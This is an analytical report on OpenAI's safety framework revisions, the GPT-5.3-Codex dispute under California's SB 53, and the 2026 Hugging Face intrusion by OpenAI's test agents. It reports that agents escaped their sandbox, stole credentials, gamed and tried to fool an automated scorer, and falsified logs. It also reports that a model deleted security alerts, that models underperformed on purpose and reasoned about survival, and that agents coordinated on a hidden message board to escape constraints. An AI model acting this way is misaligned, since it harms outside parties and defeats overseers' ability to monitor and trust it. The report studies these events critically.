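Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that the company no longer promised to run its safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models and had not included this in its list of changes. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, since it was probably a lot of work and not strictly required.

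Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A tester worried about biological risks might train a copy on thousands of worked answers to laboratory problems, then measure how much it improved. Ordinary questions don't always bring out what a model knows, so fine-tuning can show what a determined person could get from it. It also gives some warning of what the company's next version may do.

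In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would test both base models and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and to match the tests to the access an attacker would have. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example, for cases where it planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would let anyone who has them retrain it.

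Goldman and Kahn quoted no reply from OpenAI to Adler, and the announcement does not mention fine-tuning, but the framework's wording implies a defence. Customers who can only send messages to a model cannot retrain it, so testing a retrained version would measure a danger they do not pose. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, under its rules this may require a new assessment.

That defence does not cover theft. A thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them, and theft is one reason the framework requires strong security for High models. But OpenAI relies partly on these tests to decide whether a model is High. If fine-tuning would have pushed a model over the High threshold and nobody tried it, the model might get weaker protection against thieves who could fine-tune it themselves. A footnote adds to the problem because it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for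 models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has rated below High, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

In its change log, OpenAI described the revision to this part of the framework as providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. thezvi warned readers not to rely on the log, and a comparison of the two versions supports the warning.

| What OpenAI promised in 2023 | What it wrote in 2025 | Listed as a change? |
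|---|---|---|
| Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning as an example, if it releases the weights | No |
| Audits of its test results by independent third parties | Outside testing if OpenAI decides a release warrants it, when available and feasible | No |
| New tests whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Tests before each covered release, and during development if its forecasts justify them | No |
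| Documents sent to the board without the board having to ask | A board committee with "visibility" that can demand reports | No |
| A standing category for dangers nobody has yet identified | No such category | No |
| Safety drills, recommended at least once a year | Continuous attempts to break the safeguards | Yes |

Adler was therefore right, and fine-tuning was not the only omission. The loss of automatic reports to the board seems significant in hindsight, since the chair of its safety committee later testified that he had needed to ask for more data. The critics disagreed about unidentified dangers. thezvi thought watching for them was an essential part of being prepared, while Stein-Perlman thought the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

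Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that OpenAI had also ignored its promises about fine-tuned models and outside audits, and that the new line on audits was "weaker but more honest". The *Financial Times* sources had complained that OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of only its older models. If Stein-Perlman and the sources were right, the revision may have changed OpenAI's testing very little, but it removed the sentence that critics could have cited against the company.

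### Can a model pass on automated tests alone?

OpenAI defended its greater use of automated tests by saying that its testing had to keep up with more frequent releases. Advances in reasoning let it release better versions of its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI also promised that experts would continue to do "deep dives" to make sure the automated tests measured the right things.

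Under the framework, a model can pass without a deep dive. If its automated test scores stay below the preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High and recommend no further action. OpenAI calls these tests "proxies", meaning they stand in for the real danger. It describes the deep dives as periodic but sets no schedule, and the group decides when to ask for one.

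thezvi accepted that OpenAI could not avoid automated tests, given the number of models, but thought it very unwise to rely on them alone near a threshold. A model might deliberately underperform, so OpenAI should use deep dives generously whenever it was in doubt.

Stein-Perlman objected to the logic of the tests. OpenAI is right to treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, but it needs an upper bound to decide whether the model is safe. It can estimate one by adding a margin for what better testers might achieve. Suppose the warning level on a test is 60 and a model scores 52. If better prompting and tools usually add 15 points, the model should count as having reached the warning level, but OpenAI's rule as written would allow the group to clear it. OpenAI wrote that it took the uncertainty into account but gave no margin. Stein-Perlman thought a good margin would also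 reduce the need to hurry, because OpenAI would not have to finish every test before a release.

OpenAI only partly answered this criticism, because it explained why it needed faster tests but not how it would know when they were misleading. It has since moved towards the critics' position. In August 2026 it treated Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule that out, instead of waiting for a test to prove that it was.

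### Manipulation returns in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published for regulators in May 2026, reopened some of these disputes. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to undermine democracy.

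OpenAI had thus put much of what it removed in 2025 back into an official safety document. This does not strictly contradict its earlier position, because the new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. The document also does not include the tests the critics wanted. OpenAI describes three levels of danger for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, much as it argued in 2025. OpenAI now recognises manipulation as a serious risk, as the critics wanted, but it still has not published a level of persuasive power at which it would hold a model back. The definition also concentrates on organised campaigns, so it does little for the individual children and vulnerable adults Radsch had mentioned.

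The 2026 document is firmer on two other points. It has no clause about rivals, and it commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce that risk enough. An adjustment under the Preparedness Framework would therefore not excuse OpenAI from this commitment, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. The document also refers to safety margins, which Stein-Perlman had found missing in 2025, but again gives no numbers.

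OpenAI also promised to publish and justify any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days. That rule would make it harder to quietly make a change like the one Adler noticed, but it does not apply to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations.

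## Whether OpenAI kept to its revised framework

Of the three abilities OpenAI tracks, only cybersecurity has a rule about the model itself misbehaving inside the company. The first OpenAI model to reach High in that category was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, released on 5 February 2026. Within five days, a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring the rule and so breaking California's new AI law.

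### What SB 53 demands

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises legally binding. It applies in full to companies that train frontier models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including danger thresholds and the theft of model weights, but each company decides what to say about them. The last subject is the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

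A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law lets a company delete a rule it finds too strict, but requires it to follow the rule until then.

*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (AGORA, 2025) also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the state may know more than the public about how OpenAI uses its models internally.

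### The charge and the reply

The Midas Project, a group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had released a High-risk model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do.

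OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI built against misuse by customers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, a two-stage monitor, penalties for suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often do high-risk security work. Red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six prompts that got past it on every test example. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another such prompt in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because it expected such prompts to be hard to find and expected to catch people who used them. That judgment shows how much discretion the standard leaves OpenAI, but the Midas Project's complaint was about a different issue.

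Before the complaint was made, OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any High cybersecurity model used in-house needs misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

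OpenAI thus denied breaking the law and conceded that its rule was unclear.

### One row of a table, read two ways

The disputed rule is in the table of OpenAI's danger levels, which lists the risk and safeguards for each threshold. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI lists safeguards "against misalignment" that it requires "for large-scale internal deployment" and that must meet the High standard described in Appendix C.2. OpenAI mentions autonomy only in the risk column, where it wrote that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass its sandboxing (the closed environment it runs in) or its monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks.

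The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold, with the risk column only explaining why. The layout supports this reading, because OpenAI put its other conditions in the safeguards column. The misuse safeguards apply to external release and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, so a condition about autonomy would belong there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher writes in the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

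OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. The risk column describes two dangers, people using the model to attack others and the model undermining OpenAI from within. Misalignment safeguards address the second, which a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to pose. Another passage, which OpenAI did not cite in its note, also supports its reading. The framework's entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked ability, which most naturally means that the two abilities together trigger the report.

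Appendix C.2 suggests that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards also apply to models without long-range autonomy. In it, OpenAI lists arguments a company could use to show that these safeguards are good enough, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Nobody would need that argument if the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

The readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is.

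| What OpenAI knows about a High cybersecurity model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | OpenAI must show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient | The same |
| Good tests show that it lacks long-range autonomy | OpenAI must still make the case, but can rest it on those tests | OpenAI need not make the case |
| No good test exists | OpenAI must make the case on other grounds | The note gives no rule; OpenAI did not apply the safeguards |

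OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks for coding agents.

### How good the evidence on autonomy was

OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's possible hacking ability than about its possible autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, but it assumed that ability was absent. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

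The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex did so. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out such an attack without human direction. The abilities are not identical, since a model might manage an attack but need someone to restart it when it gets stuck. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure whether the model could automate attacks and still be confident, with weaker tests, that it lacked long-range autonomy.

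The results in the system card were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that measures how well a model plans multi-stage attacks.

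In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The exercise was about evading defences, so this isn't evidence that the model had bad intentions. But it did disable the monitoring, which is the kind of ability that worried OpenAI when it wrote the risk column.

OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a report on internal risks, but thought it suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research also found low rates of covert deception, though the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Apollo found the model much better at sabotage than its predecessors, and warned that this "may reduce confidence in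 safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", which was the kind of argument OpenAI had made for going without the safeguards.

A company also has a reason to conclude that its systems lack a dangerous ability. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the safety policy of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. There is no evidence that OpenAI's experts gave in either, but they were judging an ability they had no good way to measure, days or weeks before a launch.

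The Midas Project's reading of the rule is better. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but even under that reading, its evidence on autonomy was too weak to settle the matter.

### Whether any authority acted

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a company releases a model.

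The law's ban on misleading statements covered the spokesperson's statement about compliance, but in a case against it, OpenAI could have cited its published note as evidence of good faith. It might also have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex used too little computing power in training to count as a frontier model, or that the Preparedness Framework did not count as its framework under the law. It made neither of these last two arguments in its reply to Fortune.

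Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have rewritten the rule before the launch and published its reasons. Instead, it published its interpretation of the rule on launch day and promised to clarify the wording in a future version.

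That wording now matters less in law, and critics who brought the same complaint today would have much less text to hold OpenAI to. Since May 2026 the company's legal framework has been the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but does not require misalignment safeguards for a High cybersecurity model. The framework includes danger levels for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

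### The question returns in July

OpenAI's defence, which depended on the model's lack of autonomy, became harder to repeat after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards should have applied to it on either reading of the framework.

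Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also asked whether the models had reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston saw room for doubt. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe kind. But a model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal, regardless of how severe the flaws are. It is debatable whether the attack was new enough, and Hugging Face well defended enough, to qualify.

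OpenAI did not respond at the time to Fortune's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. By September the company was calling Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, which implies it had not placed GPT-5.6 Sol there.

### Who runs the framework

OpenAI did not always announce changes in who was responsible for these judgements, which left critics with less information. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness some weeks earlier, without an announcement from OpenAI. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the company had consolidated governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. This fits the framework published that month, which made the group responsible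 for overseeing the rules.

OpenAI again had a head of preparedness from February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. In May, the Frontier Governance Framework listed the head of preparedness among those who could propose changes. Scandinaro held the post for about five months. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, but a spokesperson denied this.

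The spokesperson objected to the word "disbanded" but did not dispute that the work had been split by subject. The subject leaders, the spokesperson said, reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW, which had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, later said it should have asked, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. OpenAI denied that the team was gone but did not say whether anyone still worked in a single team.

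The new arrangement does not obviously break the Preparedness Framework, whose 2025 version gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board's committee, but none to a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost their job. The case for spreading safety staff among other teams is also stronger here than it was for the Superalignment team, because these staff assess models that OpenAI is already building. Many security organisations have reorganised in the same way.

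The strongest argument against the split is that some dangers involve more than one team's subject. The February dispute was about whether a model that was good at hacking could also work alone for a long time. A cybersecurity team might leave the question of autonomy to the self-improvement team, which might see no reason to study hacking. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still combine the teams' findings, but they also have other work. The split also weakens accountability, because regulators and staff could hold one named team to its findings. TNW counted the change as the third time OpenAI had taken apart a safety group, after the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining and made it while preparing for a stock-market listing, when Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests". The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't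 show that Altman meant safety work.

### The models OpenAI slowed or halted

The best evidence that the framework still worked came within weeks of the reported break-up. After finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack, OpenAI slowed the model's development. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards, while smaller work continued. OpenAI accepted these delays in a very competitive market.

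OpenAI's stated reason is credible, because it fits both the July attack and the company's later confirmation that Astra was Critical. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested a more cynical one, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both explanations may be true. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that the July incidents had shown the need to secure training environments, but that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down.

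The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The pause was narrower, as OpenAI said it was not pausing research or customer products. OpenAI could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical on 7 August, but in February it had treated a possibly High model as High. If it specified Critical-level safeguards during August, the framework allowed it to resume development. It published Astra's system card on 3 September. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not begin the rewrite until August.

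TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so the slowdown isn't evidence that the new arrangement of safety staff works better or worse than the old one. OpenAI halted another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. That halt is evidence that OpenAI kept to its framework only if a safety finding caused it, as the warning about Critical caused the August slowdown.

### OpenAI and the California law

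OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which would have required safety tests for some models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly analysis described a later bill, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", but OpenAI did not support it until Newsom had signed it.

While the bill was pending, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the proposal in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He argued that federal testers had access to sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacked. He also warned that inconsistent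 rules would help Chinese competitors, and compared such rules to state burdens on aerospace companies during the Space Race.

His point about expertise is good. But he asked California to accept a company's signature as compliance, and a company can sign a code and then break it. Lawmakers adopted a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict. A company that then breaks the federal rules also violates the state law.

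A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and to strengthen security throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presented the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules.

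The July attack had exposed a gap in SB 53, which requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident". The term generally means an incident that causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen during a test designed to elicit it. Politico reported that the attack fell outside these rules, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

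In 2025 Lehane wanted state rules to match national and international ones. In 2026 OpenAI still sought consistent rules, promoting "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. But it was now asking for more state regulation of its own conduct, after asking for less in 2025. Calvin welcomed the request, saying it helped to have OpenAI tell policymakers that a model could be dangerous before release, but he found its statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the *Guardian* that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

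California's legislative session was in its final days, and Politico said it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The changes would not have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI asked for new duties to monitor models during development, but the reported proposals would still have let each company write its own framework and decide, before a release, how to interpret it.

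## What OpenAI admitted about the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction, in a test environment with no direct internet access. Many of them got out, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them cheat on the test. They took credentials and some private data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in or steal data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, suspecting an AI agent but not knowing whose.

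OpenAI has not denied that the agents were its own. The disputes are about what it knew before the attack, whether it could have prevented it and how much it has disclosed since.

### Five weeks of disclosures

OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, a day after its staff connected the intrusion with their test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) admitted that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off and that it needed better monitoring of internal tests. It named the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". But it called the test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. A reader could have concluded that one unusual test had gone wrong and that OpenAI had caught it.

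The company said little more for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no publication date. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and into a few more accounts during other tests. It said its review so far had found nothing else as serious.

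State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that the company had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left notes for later versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that earlier tests had found cases of disconnected monitoring systems. They also noted that OpenAI had traced the attack to its models only after Hugging Face detected it.

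Two days later, in a talk at the Black Hat computer security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had misbehaved during training before July and had also compromised its own infrastructure.

The fullest account came on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It also listed the signs its staff had seen:

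- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
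- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, an alert led to the investigation that uncovered it.

OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a failure, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". In both, it explained that the leaders who handled the 5 July response had not understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI conceded that there had been warnings, as the attorneys general had said, but it did not address the reports of disconnected monitoring.

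OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is more serious. It already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, and it was using them on many large training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. It had not used them on these hacking tests, even though hacking is its models' most dangerous skill. OpenAI estimated that if the monitoring it had in place by late August had been running in July, the security team would have received an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

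OpenAI also accepted some responsibility for the agents' behavior. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI explained that the agents had no safe way to give up, so some tried increasingly risky things. It also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded a growing amount of complicated cheating, which may have taught the model to behave this way.

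The August documents make parts of the July account look selective. OpenAI had said that its security team discovered the activity, which is true of the break-in on its own network. But on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It learned that the agents were responsible on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised them.

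The July statement that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face is also still accurate, but only because it was so narrow. On 19 July, agents running on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, regained administrator access to one of the company's internal services. OpenAI stressed that this was a separate model with different later training and that it did not intend to release it. Even so, a legislator who read the July statement would not have guessed that a model closely related to OpenAI's next release had attacked the company itself.

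### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

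OpenAI wrote in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in learning how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could trick the scoring. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would reject them. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

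The investigators' findings are strong evidence about the agents' behaviour because they come from raw transcripts and the investigators took no payment. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts and could redact anything not yet public, but the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked in the text.

The investigation is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which the investigators did not examine. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week. They left out the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) described 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI had "defined as in-scope".

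Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to this arrangement in a letter that Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) published on 9 September, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to one week. The investigators' account mostly supports him on the dates. But one of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the work had begun a week before the Black Hat talk, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A narrow scope was reasonable for a quick first look. By late August, though, OpenAI knew that the trouble had started in May and continued until 19 July, and no outsider had published an investigation of the rest of that period.

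OpenAI's account of its response depends on the work of its own staff and paid advisers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had fired some of the safety researchers involved in the investigation.

### Casar's questions

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of Congress sent Altman a letter with 23 questions and a request that OpenAI release the logs of the attack (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). In one question, they returned to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and asked what OpenAI was doing to comply with its own framework now that its models could plainly work alone for days.

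OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), the company wrote that its engineers were developing ways to shut AI systems down automatically. It said it would watch more closely which tools its models used and what steps they took, and that it had made it harder for them to reach the internet during safety tests. OpenAI did not include the logs. For much of the rest, it referred the lawmakers to its talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the software the agents had escaped through.

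These documents answer many of the 23 questions. In them, OpenAI gives a detailed timeline, confirms that two different models took part, and admits that the monitors were not running. But in a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and listed nine matters he said remained unanswered. The table compares his list with OpenAI's letter, as Reuters and Casar describe it, and with the company's published accounts.

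| What Casar said was unanswered | What OpenAI had said | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How often its models reached the internet without permission from training or testing | It described several cases from May to July but gave no total | Partly answered |
| Reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Nothing | Left unanswered |
| How it had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place | Sol's High rating was already public; it gave none for the research model; it admitted leaving many safeguards off | Partly answered |
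| How often in the past year a model used internally had exceeded its permissions, and how many cases it had disclosed | No figure | Left unanswered |
| Whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack | It named none | Left unanswered |
| The exact instructions and scoring incentives it gave the models | It described them but did not release them | Partly answered |
| Whether it had found every unauthorised action, and how it knew | In July it had found nothing else as serious "to date" | Partly answered |
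| What became of the stolen credentials and data | It said where the agents had stored some of them, and that it had preserved and removed files from one outside account | Partly answered |
| Whether it would guarantee no recurrence, and whether it would pursue self-improving AI before it could | It listed new safeguards but made neither commitment | Left unanswered |

Casar was right that OpenAI had not fully answered any of the nine, but he understated what it had published on five of them. He also made two smaller mistakes. He wrote that agents had tried to alter their records "to avoid detection", but Wijk and colleagues found they were trying to fool the scorer. And he wrote that OpenAI had let the tests continue after both the June and July alerts, which is true of June, but in July the company paused its hacking tests for about two days.

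Casar's demand for the logs was the hardest for OpenAI to meet in public, because raw logs would contain working attack methods and possibly other companies' passwords. But OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood read unredacted transcripts, and it could have offered Casar's staff similar access.

The missing numbers are harder to excuse. A count of how often models had exceeded their permissions would not have helped an attacker, and it would have let Congress see whether the July attack was a freak event. OpenAI was still reviewing old records in August and might not have had a reliable count, but it could have said so.

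Pressure came from both parties. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent Altman 16 questions of his own, with a deadline of 1 October.

### California's complaint

Unlike Casar, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to make OpenAI answer. He announced an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He did not rely on SB 53's duty to report incidents, which did not cover the attack.

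Bonta's main argument, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks, and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed the models' safeguards for testing while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control, and in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, much as Leike had in 2024.

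OpenAI's August report includes points that could be used in the company's defence. OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was secure. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI also called the incident unprecedented, implying that it had no reason to expect it.

A company that knows its models look for ways out can foresee an escape without knowing which route they will take. OpenAI repaired the flaw it found on 5 July, restarted the tests two days later and did not turn on the monitors that read the models' reasoning. On this evidence, Bonta has a strong case that OpenAI should have foreseen an escape. It is less obvious that OpenAI should have foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company, though the agents had already been cooperating on the message board for weeks.

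He also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is harder to prove. Ignoring the signs is very different from missing them, and OpenAI says that the team that saw them in May was not the one in charge in July. The court may have to decide how far one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

### More than 80 incidents

Bonta also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026) treats them all as undisclosed, but if OpenAI had published 27, it had withheld more than 50.

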